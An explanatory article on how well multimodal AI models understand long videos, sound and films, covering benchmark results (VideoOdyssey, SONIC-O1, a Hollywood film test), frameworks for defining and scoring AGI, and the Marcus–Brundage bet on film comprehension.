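VideoOdyssey, a benchmark from May 2026, has 100 videos lasting between one hour and more than four. They include films, television, surveillance footage and recordings from wearable cameras. On the 1,618 visual questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 56.3% and people scored 84.4%. On the 1,062 questions that also need sound, it scored 46.1% and people scored 80.7%. Counting was especially hard. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 34.2% on the visual counting questions, and people scored 74.3%.

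The models received far less information than the people did. Commercial models received 128 frames per video for the picture questions, or one every 51 seconds for a video of average length. At that rate, a ten-second event has about a 20% chance of appearing in at least one frame.

He and colleagues therefore also gave models only the stretch of video each question required. In one version they kept the frames as far apart as before, and in the other they allowed up to 128 frames, with at most one per second. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to the picture questions, grouped by certificate length in minutes.

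| Model and input | Under 0.5 | 0.5 to 3 | 3 to 15 | 15 to 60 | Over 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole video | 47.1 | 49.5 | 53.8 | 54.4 | 50.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, stretch, same spacing | 50.1 | 55.2 | 59.1 | 54.0 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, stretch, more frames | 67.9 | 72.3 | 56.9 | 38.6 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, whole video | 41.0 | 42.7 | 43.1 | 39.0 | 31.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, stretch, same spacing | 41.9 | 44.0 | 47.2 | 38.7 | 38.6 |
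| Qwen3-VL-235B, stretch, more frames | 61.0 | 67.0 | 60.1 | 48.5 | 31.7 |

When given the whole video, Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well on questions with the longest certificates as on those with the shortest. People's accuracy fell from 90.7% on the shortest to 74.5% on the longest, so the gap between them and the model shrank from 44 points to 24. One would expect the gap to grow instead if remembering distant events were the model's main weakness.

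Sparse frames explain much of the gap with people on short certificates. Telling Gemini 2.5 Pro where to look raised its score by only three points, while sampling frames more closely added another 18 and still left it 23 points behind people. On questions that also need sound, Gemini 3 Flash's main difficulty was finding the right stretch. Telling it where to look, without sampling frames more closely, raised its score on the shortest certificates from 44.7% to 67.6%.

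The results are harder to explain for questions with long certificates, meaning those that need 15 to 60 minutes of video. On these questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 54.4% to 38.6% when it received 128 frames from the relevant stretch instead of 128 from the whole video. He et al. attribute the drop to the density of information in such stretches. But Qwen3-VL-235B gained more than nine points from the same change, so the cause may be particular to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

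He and colleagues also warn against attributing differences between columns to certificate length. Certificates average more than half an hour for questions about counting and order but little more than a minute for questions that ask for a description, so the columns compare different tasks as well as different lengths. Google and others have released newer models since these tests, so the scores may understate what current models can do.

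### Saying when something happened

A model can answer questions about a conversation correctly but fail to identify when events in it happened. *SONIC-O1* (Radwan, Emmanouilidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 231 videos of real interactions, including job interviews, medical consultations and court proceedings. Gemini 3 Pro answered 81.4% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. It identified the start and end of an event only 25.4% of the time, and no open model reached 3% on this task.

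An answer counts as a success if the time it shares with the correct interval is at least half of the total time the two cover together. Suppose the model gives the right duration, d, but is off by s seconds. The overlap is then

(d − s)/(d + s),

which is at least one half only if s is no more than d/3. For a remark lasting six seconds, an error of more than two seconds fails. This is much stricter than choosing from five options, so the difference between 81.4% and 25.4% overstates how much worse the model's sense of time is than the rest of its comprehension.

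Gemini 3 Pro's success rate at finding events fell from 50.6% on videos under five minutes to 18.6% on those over twenty minutes, while its multiple-choice score stayed around 80%. Radwan and colleagues attribute the fall to the difficulty of tracking events over longer periods. But in both tasks the models received segments of at most three minutes, however long the full video was.

The fall may come partly from models measuring time from the wrong point. The answer key counts from the start of the full video, but models often counted from the start of the segment, giving 50 seconds, for example, instead of 550. This makes the answer wrong in any segment after the first, and longer videos have more of those segments. Radwan and colleagues describe the mistake as systematic in some open models, so it may explain less of Gemini's decline.

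Newer models still have this weakness. On OmniCompass, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored far lower at finding when things happened than at answering questions, although the two tasks are scored differently.

### Understanding films or remembering them

Another problem with using films as tests is that models have been trained on text about them. A model could explain the ending of a famous film from reviews and plot summaries without processing any of its frames.

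Bamman, Chang and colleagues (2026) built the test in *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* from 61 box-office successes, all released no later than 1963 and probably out of copyright. Seven of the researchers watched the films in full and wrote 779 questions with four options each. Some questions are about the plot, the order of events or who knows what. For example, one asks who first sees a doctor enter a room during a declaration of love, and the options include the audience as well as the characters. Other questions require much less understanding of the story, such as which character is shown smoking.

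The team then gave three leading models only the title and year of each film. The models got 39% to 41% of the questions right, compared with 25% for guessing. The team removed 151 questions to bring the average down to about the guessing rate, leaving 628. The table shows the percentage of the remaining questions that three smaller models got right with different inputs. The captions are written descriptions of each minute or so of the film, including its sound.

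| Input | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 26.6 | 25.2 | 22.1 |
| Transcript of the dialogue | 48.1 | 39.2 | 36.9 |
| 256 frames, no sound | 39.3 | 34.2 | n/a |
| Whole film with sound | 61.1 | n/a | n/a |
| All the captions | 58.9 | 48.1 | 45.9 |
| Captions found by searching | 30.3 | 26.0 | 41.2 |
| Frames found by searching | 28.8 | 24.8 | 26.1 |

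Gemini 3 Flash scored 61.1% with the whole film and about the guessing rate without it, so most of its correct answers depended on the film. Memory may still have helped a little. The model named the film from five frames in 28.4% of attempts, and it did better on films where it had answered more questions correctly without watching. But it did slightly worse on films with more web search results, whereas heavy reliance on memorised plots would have made it do better on them.

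Team members answered 133 questions they hadn't written, about ten of the films, and scored 82.0%. They could go back to the film as often as they liked. Their mistakes came partly from ambiguous options and easily missed scenes. They answered about 13 questions per film, while the filtered set has ten, so their sample probably included some that the team later removed. The 21-point gap between people and the model is therefore approximate. It also covers only one fairly small model, the only one given whole films with sound, and doesn't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

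The earlier Movie Facts and Fibs test shows why the filtering matters. According to *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Movies?* (2025), it contains 53 full-length films, averaging 88 minutes, and 868 pairs of claims, each with one true and one false claim. Bamman and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 66.3% of the claims correctly from the title and date alone. Since guessing would get half of them right, this corresponds to knowing about a third of the answers and guessing the rest. A score of 70% would therefore be weak evidence that a model had followed the films.

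Another remedy is to use obscure material. *Long Story Short* (2024) tested models on 95 complete short films that they were unlikely to have seen in training. This helps avoid the memory problem, but the films average less than 13 minutes, much shorter than a feature film.

### Longer context, compressed memory and search

The simplest way to handle a long video is to enlarge the context window and put the whole video into it. The software samples frames from beginning to end, and the model can use any of the resulting tokens when it answers. This avoids having to choose the important scenes in advance, but a two-hour film fits into a million tokens only in reduced detail.

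Gemini 3 Flash scored 21.8 points higher on whole films with sound than on 256 silent frames. Much of the gain probably came from the dialogue, since a transcript alone helped more than the frames did. Extra frames alone made little difference. Across six models, going from 64 frames to 256 raised the score by at most 3.6 points. On VideoOdyssey, doubling the frames from 64 to 128 raised Qwen3-VL-235B's score from 38.1% to 40.6% and slightly lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's. One frame every 51 seconds still misses most brief events, and the extra frames give the model more irrelevant images to sort through.

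A second approach compresses the video into a smaller record. Bamman and colleagues cut each film into pieces of about a minute, without splitting any camera shot. Gemini 3 Flash generated a caption for each piece from its video and sound. Software added times to the captions and joined them in order, and the answering model received this text instead of the film.

Using captions worked well. Gemini 3 Flash scored 58.9% from the captions, too close to its 61.1% from the whole film to count as a real difference. GPT-5-mini rose from 34.2% with silent frames to 48.1% with the captions. Sound was again important, since Gemini 3 Flash scored only 46.0% when the captions were written from frames alone.

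The weakness is that the captioner selects what to record before anyone asks a question. If the caption for Owen's scene records only that he tidied Ruth's desk, later reasoning can't recover the letter. Captions can also include outside knowledge, since a model that recognises a famous film may describe a scene using plot details from its training data. Other methods merge or discard tokens instead of writing text. Tao and colleagues consider sound harder to compress this way than pictures, because sound depends on an unbroken sequence.

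The third approach is an agent, a model that searches the video for relevant moments. One agent that Bamman and colleagues tested starts with eight frames from a pool of 64. If it isn't confident of an answer, it requests up to four more, which software selects by how well they match a description. It can repeat this a limited number of times. The agent barely beat guessing, whichever model it used. It had no access to the dialogue, and a pool of 64 frames leaves out most of a film.

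Another agent searched the captions, which were much better material. Gemini 3 Flash scored only 30.3% when it searched them, about half its score when it read all of them, and GPT-5-mini fell from 48.1% to 26.0%. Both scores are close to what the models got from the question alone, which could mean that they rarely searched or usually retrieved the wrong passages. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost less than five points, so the result depends heavily on how well the model searches.

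He and colleagues tested a more elaborate agent, Deep Video Discovery, on 150 questions from VideoOdyssey. It raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 50.7% to 52.7%, a gain of three questions. It gained five questions on certificates under three minutes and lost two on longer ones. With GPT-4.1-mini, it gained about nine questions on the shorter certificates and lost about nine on the longer ones.

These numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense. An agent can search for "Owen hides a letter" and find one scene. It can't search for every moment when a man is absent, and if it retrieves three of his five appearances, nothing in the results shows that two are missing. Agents that can reload sound and extra frames, as Google's September 2026 feature does, should be better at finding details. To count or track things, they would still have to go through the whole stretch of video.

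### Live video

All of these methods assume that the recording is complete, but a model that watches live has to answer while events are still unfolding. Unless it keeps a full recording, it must select which details to retain before it is clear which ones will matter. It must also decide when to speak. An assistant watching Ruth's kitchen would be useful if it mentioned the haze before the alarm went off, but a correct explanation afterwards would come too late to save the dinner. If it gave a warning every time steam rose from a pan, she would soon switch it off. Tao and colleagues list several methods for processing video as it arrives, some of which compress older tokens to make room for new ones, but LVOmniBench gives models finished recordings. A test of live comprehension would have to score the timing of each answer, count false alarms, and accept "I don't know yet" when the evidence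 hadn't arrived.

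## How narrow competence is told apart from general competence

A competence is general to the extent that it persists when conditions change, so researchers can find its limits by changing the conditions and comparing the scores. For example, Gemini 3 Flash did much better on questions about old Hollywood films when it received the whole films with sound than when it received silent frames. It can follow films, but saying that it understands them would be too generous.

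### Four ways to be narrow

The simplest kind of narrow system does only a few tasks. Software that detects smoke in camera footage might detect the haze in Ruth and Owen's kitchen before either of them noticed it, but it couldn't determine who was to blame.

A model's competence can also depend on the answer format. A model that picks "Ruth is annoyed" from a list may not produce that answer without the list, because the options direct it to Ruth's mood. On SONIC-O1, Gemini 3 Pro was much better at multiple-choice questions than at locating events in time, although stricter scoring of the locating task accounts for part of the difference.

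Other systems succeed with only one kind of material. Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on MMAR's short recordings but poorly at identifying sounds in VideoOdyssey's feature-length videos, partly because it also had to find the right moment.

A model may succeed only with a particular input setup. Claude Opus 5 got far more everyday questions right when it could enlarge pictures and extract more frames. A company that installed it without those tools would get the lower accuracy.

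A model's competence is narrower than people's in a given respect if the same change to a test lowers its score more than theirs, say by 30 points rather than 5. A fall in the model's score alone is not enough to show this, because people's scores can fall too. People recognised fewer of the shapes hidden in moving dots, for example, when the frame rate dropped.

### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

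The AI researcher François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a high score shows skill, which is only the product of intelligence. A developer can obtain skill by building knowledge of a task into a system or giving it a lot of practice. With unlimited amounts of either, a system could do well on any number of tasks and still fail at a new one. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills across a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had, and how far the test departs from that experience.

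Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions about kitchen mishaps correctly. One was trained on ten million labelled clips of kitchen mishaps, and the other on ordinary video plus a hundred such clips. They are equally skilled, but the second is more intelligent by Chollet's measure. It is also more likely to answer correctly when a video shows a neglected car engine in a garage.

A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts such efficiency as a manifestation of it. The video and sound benchmarks described so far measure skill, and nobody can convert their scores into efficiency without knowing what each model trained on, which companies rarely disclose.

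ARC-AGI-3 avoids part of this difficulty by measuring how a model learns during the test. It consists of abstract, turn-based games without instructions, so the player must discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, which runs it, defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The test counts a player's actions as a measure of how much experience the player needed. About 500 members of the public supplied the human baseline, which for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it.

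According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence that it learns quickly in games of this kind. However, the count includes only experience within the game, not what the model learned about games in training or what a person learned in childhood.

The score also depended on the setup. In ARC Prize's standard setup, where the model carries forward only the notes it writes, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. With a setup that uses OpenAI's features to preserve hidden reasoning between moves, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort setting, and OpenAI's launch announcement gives the 99.9%. This setup may be the fairer comparison with people, who remember their thoughts from one move to the next, but ARC Prize believes that a future AGI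 should manage with the standard one. ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike most of the real world.

### Performance and breadth

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind separated performance from generality. Performance is how well a system does a given task compared with people. Generality is "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold" (quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, 2025).

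*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) defines a "competent" general system as one that performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks. An "expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, counts as virtuoso but narrow. Morris and colleagues placed the chatbots of about 2024 at the lowest level of general AI, "emerging".

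If general competence means reaching a threshold on most tasks, the result depends on how the assessor divides up the tasks. Suppose a model reaches the threshold on 50 office tasks but fails every task involving video or sound. If the list has one entry for understanding video, the model passes 50 of 51 tasks. If the assessor splits that entry into 60 tasks, such as matching voices to faces and telling an alarm from a kettle, the model passes 50 of 110, which is less than half.

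According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that Morris and colleagues allow only two degrees of breadth, narrow and general. They propose five instead, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) makes a simpler change, adding a "broad" category between narrow and general for systems that handle complex tasks in several domains. A model that works well with text and code but poorly with scenes and sounds would fit this category.

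### Separate scores for seeing and hearing

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the range and level of ability of a well-educated adult. It divides ability into ten domains using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. Each domain is worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories.

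The table shows its marks in the domains most relevant to video and sound.

| Domain | Ability | Maximum | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | Interpreting images and short clips | 4 | 2 |
| Vision | Producing images and video | 3 | 2 |
| Vision | Visual reasoning | 2 | 0 |
| Vision | Scanning a complex picture | 1 | 0 |
| Hearing | Transcribing speech | 4 | 4 |
| Hearing | Speaking naturally | 3 | 2 |
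| Hearing | Distinguishing speech sounds, rhythm and music | 3 | 0 |
| Working memory | Visual, including long videos | 4 | 1 |
| Working memory | Auditory | 2 | 0 |
| Working memory | Across senses | 2 | 1 |

These totals measure production as well as comprehension. Three of the ten marks for vision reward producing pictures, and three of the ten for hearing reward the model's own voice. Without those marks, GPT-5 scores two out of seven for vision and four out of seven for hearing, all four from transcription. The hearing domain has no separate mark for recognising everyday noises, although auditory working memory includes remembering sound effects. A system could therefore get full marks for hearing without showing that it can recognise the sound of a smoke alarm.

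The scores are also old. In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues publish the results still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. They designed the tasks so that anyone can grade a model by hand, but no current model has an official profile.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a more basic objection. Decades of research show what these tests measure in people, but whether the adapted versions measure the same thing in machines remains an open question. A psychologist can infer something about a person's hearing in general from a short rhythm test, because related abilities tend to go together in people, but a model could learn to compare rhythms without getting better at anything else.

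In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a different framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). It lists ten faculties, including perception, attention, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and social cognition. Perception includes video understanding, speaker identification, locating sounds and combining the senses, which would be tested for every combination of senses. The tests would stay private and use varied formats, and an independent party would check them. These rules address several of the kinds of narrowness above, especially dependence on one answer format.

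One framework compares a system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and reports the percentage of them that the system outperforms. On tasks that nearly everyone finds easy, a small shortfall in score can mean a very low percentile. If people average 93% on a test with a standard deviation of four points, and their scores follow a bell curve, a model that scores 85% does worse than about 98% of them. On research mathematics, where most people would score zero, a few correct answers would put a model above almost everyone.

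The framework has no results yet for real systems, and the published profiles are hypothetical. Burnell and colleagues consider existing benchmarks inadequate for profiling real systems, particularly on attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. In Google's announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) invited outside researchers to build the missing tests in a competition.

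### The rule for combining scores decides the verdict

Suppose a system scores 95 on knowledge, 95 on mathematics, 95 on writing and 10 on understanding scenes. Whether it looks nearly general or hopelessly lopsided depends on how someone combines the four numbers. Most of the possible rules belong to one family, the generalised mean:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p).

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses the generalized mean, a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p, to measure how much a system's strengths can make up for its weaknesses. With p = 1, it is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. The limit at p = 0 is the geometric mean, and p = −1 gives the harmonic mean. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

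Some definitions implicitly use the lowest score. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that beats the median person in all ten faculties, so a system that is weak in even one fails the test. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) marks a system on each family of abilities by its worst result on any set of tests in that family. The system reaches a level only if it passes in every family.

| Rule | Result for 95, 95, 95 and 10 | Used in |
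|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 73.8 | *A Definition of AGI* |
| Geometric mean | 54.1 | Fourati's comparison |
| Harmonic mean | 30.4 | Fourati's comparison |
| Minimum | 10 | Burnell and colleagues' all-faculties profile; *The Geometry of Benchmarks* |
| Share of abilities above a threshold of 50 | 3 out of 4 | *Levels of AGI*, in effect |

The right rule for combining the scores depends on the work. Suppose each score is a chance of success. If each job needs only one of the four abilities, chosen at random, the system succeeds 73.8% of the time, which is the arithmetic mean. If every job needs all four and failures are independent, it succeeds 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.10, or 8.6% of the time. The geometric mean is the fourth root of that product. Minding a kitchen while someone is out is closer to the second case, because a model that fails to notice smoke can't make up for it with skill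 at mathematics.

A model can sometimes use its strengths to make up for its weaknesses. One that hears poorly can read subtitles, for example. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create an illusion of generality. Subtitles help with questions about what was said, but not with questions that depend on a speaker's tone or on a sound the subtitles leave out, such as an alarm.

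The choice of rule matters only when the required score is below 100%, because the average reaches 100% only if every domain does. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) uses a score above 95% on the Hendrycks scale as the threshold for its forecast. A system with full marks in nine domains and just over half marks in vision would meet that threshold. *A Definition of AGI*, which Khoja co-wrote, warns that a total score can hide a crippling weakness and recommends reporting the whole profile of scores.

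When Fourati applied the stricter rules to GPT-5, its score of 58 (from slightly different figures than the published 57) fell to 16 with the geometric mean and to zero with the harmonic mean. The 16 means little because it depends on the number Fourati substituted for GPT-5's score of zero for storing memories. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so he used one millionth of full marks instead. Using 1% would have given about 39. He prefers to average the results over p from −1 to 1, which gives 24, but that number depends on the same substitution. The stricter rules expose the weakness in storing memories, but a reader can see it just as well in the list of ten scores.

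### Whether one ability lies behind many scores

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists explain the pattern with a common factor they call general intelligence. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the term in psychology describes these correlations, not simply the number of things a person can do. If a similar factor existed in AI models, a high mathematics score would be a reason to expect good video comprehension too.

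Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings. Its summary gives 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, but its description of the method gives them in the opposite order. The categories are mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", with no separate category for video or sound.

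A second analysis, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from 2025, does include video. It uses principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the difference between models as possible, then for a second sum unrelated to the first. In effect, it describes the score of model i on test j as

aⱼgᵢ + bⱼhᵢ + a remainder,

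where g and h are properties of the model, and a and b are weights that belong to the test. The first component accounted for about half of the variation, and all its listed weights were positive, as one would expect of a general factor.

Video-MME is not among the twelve tests that carry 80% of the first component's weight, but it stands out in the second component, with a weight of −0.35. Tests in which a model operates a computer have positive weights there, so models that did unusually well on those tests relative to their general level tended to do worse on video. The second component mostly separated Anthropic's Claude models from OpenAI's. It was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI had filled in missing scores using similar models, so the result for video may rest on few real measurements. None of the tests listed for either component measures hearing, and a statistical analysis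 can't reveal a separate auditory ability if the data contain no such tests.

Test scores may also correlate across models simply because companies improve separate abilities at the same time. If one team at a company improves mathematics and another improves video, and neither team's work helps the other's, four successive models might score 20, 40, 60 and 80 in mathematics and 10, 20, 30 and 40 in video. The two tests would rank the models identically, even though the abilities are unrelated. Epoch AI acknowledges that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

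Comparisons between models of similar age are more informative. Gemini 3 Flash beats Seed2.0-Mini on Video-MME-v2 but scores lower on three tests of motion, which is hard to explain with a single factor. Studies of language models have found different numbers of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three with another from that year that found only one. It attributes such conflicts partly to the tests, which may not cover all the relevant abilities.

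Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the common component. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and companies improve them all at once because customers want them all. Scores would look much the same in both worlds. To tell them apart, researchers would have to improve one ability on purpose and see what happens to the others.

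### Training on one task and testing on another

In a transfer experiment, researchers train a model on one task, A, and test it on another, B. To test transfer in video, they could start with several identical copies of a model. One copy trains on the order of events, with a reward for each correct answer. A second trains directly on B, for instance matching voices to faces. A third, the control, gets the same amount of training on unrelated video, because any extra practice may teach a model how to lay out its answers. The transfer is then

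T = (B after training on A − B for the control)/(B after training on B − B for the control).

If the control scores 50 on B, direct training raises the score to 70, and training on event order instead raises it to 54, then T is 0.2. Training on event order has produced a fifth of the gain from direct training. A T near 1 would mean that training on event order improved something the two tasks share, and a negative T would mean that it made the model worse at B.

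Task B should also use a different format and different material. A model rewarded for choosing the right option may learn to eliminate wrong ones, which would help on any multiple-choice test and look like better comprehension. Open-ended questions about a different kind of footage would show whether this had happened.

Several results already described are relevant to transfer, although none comes from this design. V-JEPA 2 was trained to predict missing pieces of video and, with some further training, could handle tasks as different as recognising actions and guiding a robot arm. By contrast, the two models trained on videos of moving dots didn't carry the skill over even to new videos of the same kind.

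The evidence on reasoning skills is mixed. WeMM-Video was trained partly on reasoning tasks in text and still images. Reasoning before it answered helped it with videos of scientific experiments but made it worse at judging distances and layouts. This compares the same model with and without reasoning first, so it doesn't show what the training on text and images contributed.

Companies' spending is also weak evidence about whether competence is narrow or general. Epoch AI notes that developers are investing heavily in training environments for particular industries. They might be doing this because skills don't transfer between tasks, or because training on many specialised tasks produces skills that transfer.

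### Two readings of GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether the model qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Johnson, one of the experts Information Age asked about the claim, replied that a high benchmark score shows strong performance on that benchmark but can't by itself show that a system belongs to a different category of intelligence.

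The model's abilities are uneven. It excels at research mathematics and at finding controls in screenshots, and it learns unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people. On the everyday questions of Humanity's Sixth Sense, it scores 53.6%, while people score 93.1%, and it is especially weak at judging what someone in the scene could reach. Its hearing is harder to assess because the published results on MMAU-Pro and VideoOdyssey predate it.

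This profile fares differently under the measures above. GPT-6 Astra does well on the efficiency that ARC Prize measures. It would fail the requirement to beat the median person in every faculty if the everyday questions are a fair sample of perception or social cognition, since few adults would score as low as 53.6%. The same weakness would barely lower an average of ten domains. The model's everyday score is about 58% of the human score, so 58 in vision and 100 in each of the other nine domains would still average almost 96.

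One reading of the profile is that the model is a large collection of narrow skills. Even within vision, it is not equally good at locating a button and judging an arm's reach, though both depend on position. It is strong in mathematics and software, where a program can check answers during training. On this reading, the model will do well wherever OpenAI has trained it enough, and people overestimate its generality because they can't see what it was trained on.

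The other reading is that the model has general reasoning but weak senses. Khoja and Hiscott make this case for models of 2025. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of completing visual patterns, the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as text, and then beat most people. Enlarging the puzzles in an earlier ARC test sharply lowered models' scores, although the logic was the same. Guo and colleagues' error labels are uncertain, but they provide similar evidence, with far more errors classed as failures of perception than as faulty conclusions. A system with weak senses could still be general. Burnell and colleagues allow that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. A well-educated adult deaf from birth would lose most of the ten marks for hearing on the Hendrycks scale, but nobody would call that person's intelligence narrow.

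The comparison with a deaf person is limited because someone who can't hear knows it and asks what the noise was, whereas GPT-6 Astra misjudged the plough chains on all three attempts without requesting a closer look. A system that doesn't detect when its perception has failed has a problem with metacognition as well as perception.

One way to test the two readings is to replace the kitchen clip with a full written description that mentions the haze and the alarm among dozens of irrelevant details. If the model did as well as people who read the same text, its senses were the problem, but if it still missed why Ruth was annoyed, the problem was something else. Results for Raven's matrices may not carry over to scenes, because every square in a puzzle matters, which makes puzzles easy to put into text. The closest evidence for scenes comes from the Hollywood films, where written captions raised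 GPT-5-mini's score but most of its gap with people remained. However, another model wrote those captions and may have left out details that mattered.

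## Watching a film as a test of general intelligence

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, proposed in 2014 testing a machine's intelligence by having it watch something and answer questions about it. Following a film is also the first task listed in his later bets about AGI. A film combines speech, pictures, physical events, motives and jokes, so a system that is weak in any of these ought to have trouble with it. But a model can learn much of a film's story without watching it, and a capable model can fail if it receives too little of the film.

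### From chatbots to television

Marcus made the proposal after a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled about a third of the judges in a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. The program posed as a sarcastic 13-year-old from Odessa and dodged questions. When a computer scientist asked it how many legs a camel has, it answered between two and four.

Marcus wanted a test that a program couldn't pass by being evasive. In Scientific American's *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he recalls suggesting in a New Yorker blog post that a program should be able to answer questions about "any arbitrary TV program or YouTube video". His examples included why Russia invaded Crimea and why Walter White, the main character of the series *Breaking Bad*, considered having his partner killed. Both would be poor questions today, because a language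 model could answer them from news reports and episode summaries without any video. Marcus evidently saw this risk, since he suggested using films and books that nobody had yet summarised on the web, according to Vice's *Forget the Turing Test We Need a Turing Championship*.

He soon gave up on finding a single decisive test. In January 2015 he and two colleagues gathered about 50 researchers in Texas, and the group settled on a competition with several events. He reasoned that no single test measures athletic ability either.

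*Toward a Comprehension Challenge, Using Crowdsourcing as a Tool* (Paritosh and Marcus, 2016) proposes a way to write the questions. Three people play a game about a film, story or recording. The "reader" and the judge have access to it, but the "guesser" doesn't. In each round, the reader or the guesser asks a question, both answer it, and the judge tries to tell which answer came from the reader. Everyone then sees the question and both answers, so the guesser gradually learns the story. The game ends when new questions no longer help the judge do better than chance.

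The guesser works like a blind control that improves with every round. "Why is Ruth annoyed?" would be a good opening question for the kitchen clip, but once earlier answers had mentioned a pan and an alarm, the guesser could probably answer it too. The reader would then need to ask something harder to guess, such as whether Owen looked up when he nodded.

### Five tasks, then ten

In May 2022 Elon Musk said that he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet him $100,000 that it wouldn't arrive by then. He listed five things that AI would be unable to do in 2029:

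- watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including who the characters are and what motivates them
- answer such questions reliably about a novel
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs
- convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that software can check

Musk would win if AI managed at least three of the tasks. In 2024 Marcus clarified that a single system had to do them all. He had ordered the tasks from those easiest for most people to those requiring expertise, with the film first. Others joined Marcus's side and raised the stake to $500,000, but a week after the letter Musk had not replied. In a follow-up article with a co-author, Marcus (2022) accused Musk of misleading the public about how far AI still had to go.

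Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, took the other side of Marcus's bet. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* gives the terms, dated 30 December 2024. Marcus and Brundage dropped cooking so the bet wouldn't depend on robots, and expanded the list to ten tasks at three levels.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; follow a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
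| Experts | Write legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs |
| The most capable people | Write Pulitzer-quality books; write Oscar-quality screenplays; make Nobel-quality discoveries; convert proofs into checkable form |

This version of the film task is more detailed than the one in the letter. The system has to watch a mainstream film it has not seen before, without reading reviews. It must follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, and answer questions about the characters, their conflicts and how their motives change. It must also summarise the film without giving away spoilers or making anything up.

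If AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Both promise to donate their amounts whoever wins, so in effect the winner decides where all $22,000 goes. In an ordinary bet at these odds, Brundage would need a chance of winning above 91% to come out ahead on average.

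The outcome of the bet may have little to do with films. AI can fail at most two tasks, so Marcus would win if it failed to produce the books, the screenplays and the discoveries, even if it followed every film perfectly. In January 2025, forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance in *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. A month earlier, a related forecast listed in Metaculus' *Will AI be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions* put the chance of AI being able to watch a film and say what is going on before 2030 at 99%. The deadlines and conditions differ, but the forecasters evidently did not expect the film to be the hard part.

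### What the argument assumes

Following a film is good evidence of general intelligence only if it requires many different abilities, no shortcut can replace those abilities, and a system that has them for films can also use them elsewhere.

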